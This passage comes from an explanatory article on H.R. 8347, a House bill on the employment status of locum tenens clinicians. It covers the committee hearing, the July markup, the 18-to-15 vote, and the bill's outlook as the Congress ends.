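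Congress would have to vote again to add nurses, and opponents could fight that proposal then. The risk of setting a precedent is therefore a reason to draft the bill narrowly, for instance by excluding shifts that clinicians bid for on an app. It would be a decisive reason to reject the bill only if the bill did little good.

### What members asked

Published accounts of the hearing don't show that anyone tested the comparison. Neither Citizen Portal's summary nor a report by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, mentions anyone asking Wells a question. The SHRM report doesn't mention her at all and presents the dispute as one between the bill's supporters and Omar.

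Citizen Portal's AI-written summary reports that the chairman asked whether legal uncertainty discourages facilities from using locums, and that several witnesses distinguished locums from gig nursing platforms. The summary calls the chairman "Wahlberg", probably meaning Tim Walberg, who chairs the full committee, and misspells three witnesses' names. It also omits Wells, but given these errors, that is weak evidence that nobody questioned her.

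An obvious question for Wells would have been whether she considers a locum anesthesiologist misclassified. She told Kiley in 2024 that she would "absolutely" make contractors employees, but she was talking about gig workers. If she had said no about the anesthesiologist, the bill's supporters could have quoted her. To defend a yes, she would have needed an argument that isn't in her written statement.

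### From committee approval to the end of the Congress

Owens offered a new version of the bill at the committee's markup in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8347* (2026) replaces the whole text but changes almost none of the wording. It changes "physician's assistant" to "physician assistant" and, in the contract clause, "such services" to "the provision of such services". It does not resolve the uncertainty about "the entity" and the continuous year.

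On 21 July the committee adopted this version by voice vote and then approved the bill 18 to 15, according to a record of the markup from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. Democrats proposed amendments to several of the other nine bills that day but none to H.R. 8347. Those amendments repeatedly failed 15 to 18, so the vote on this bill was probably along party lines too. When Rep. Burgess Owens's office announced the result, it mentioned the FLSA but not the law on unions.

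The House left for a five-week recess a few days later, Legis1 reported. Modern Action, a site that tracks bills, still lists the committee's vote as the latest action. A related bill has made less progress and remains in committee. LegiScan's *Rural and Underserved Health Care Staffing Act* (2026) describes this February proposal by two Republicans, Earl Carter and Neal Dunn, to recognize the clinical role of locum doctors.

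H.R. 8347 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. To become law before then, it would have to pass both houses in about four weeks. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so the bill would need support from Democrats. Leaders could attach it to a larger bill that has to pass before the end of the year, but the committee's narrow vote suggests Democrats would resist.

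Owens or another member could introduce the same text in the new Congress. But Democrats won the House in November, so they will choose the committee's chair and decide which bills it considers. Supporters could try to force a vote with a discharge petition, but they would need 218 signatures, including some from Democrats. A compromise might have a better chance, perhaps one that covers only shortage areas or keeps overtime for advanced practice clinicians.

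Unless Congress passes a statute, the Labor Department's new rule will guide how the department treats locums under the FLSA from 22 January 2027. The rule doesn't apply to the NLRA, so the National Labor Relations Board and the courts will continue to decide whether locums can join a union.
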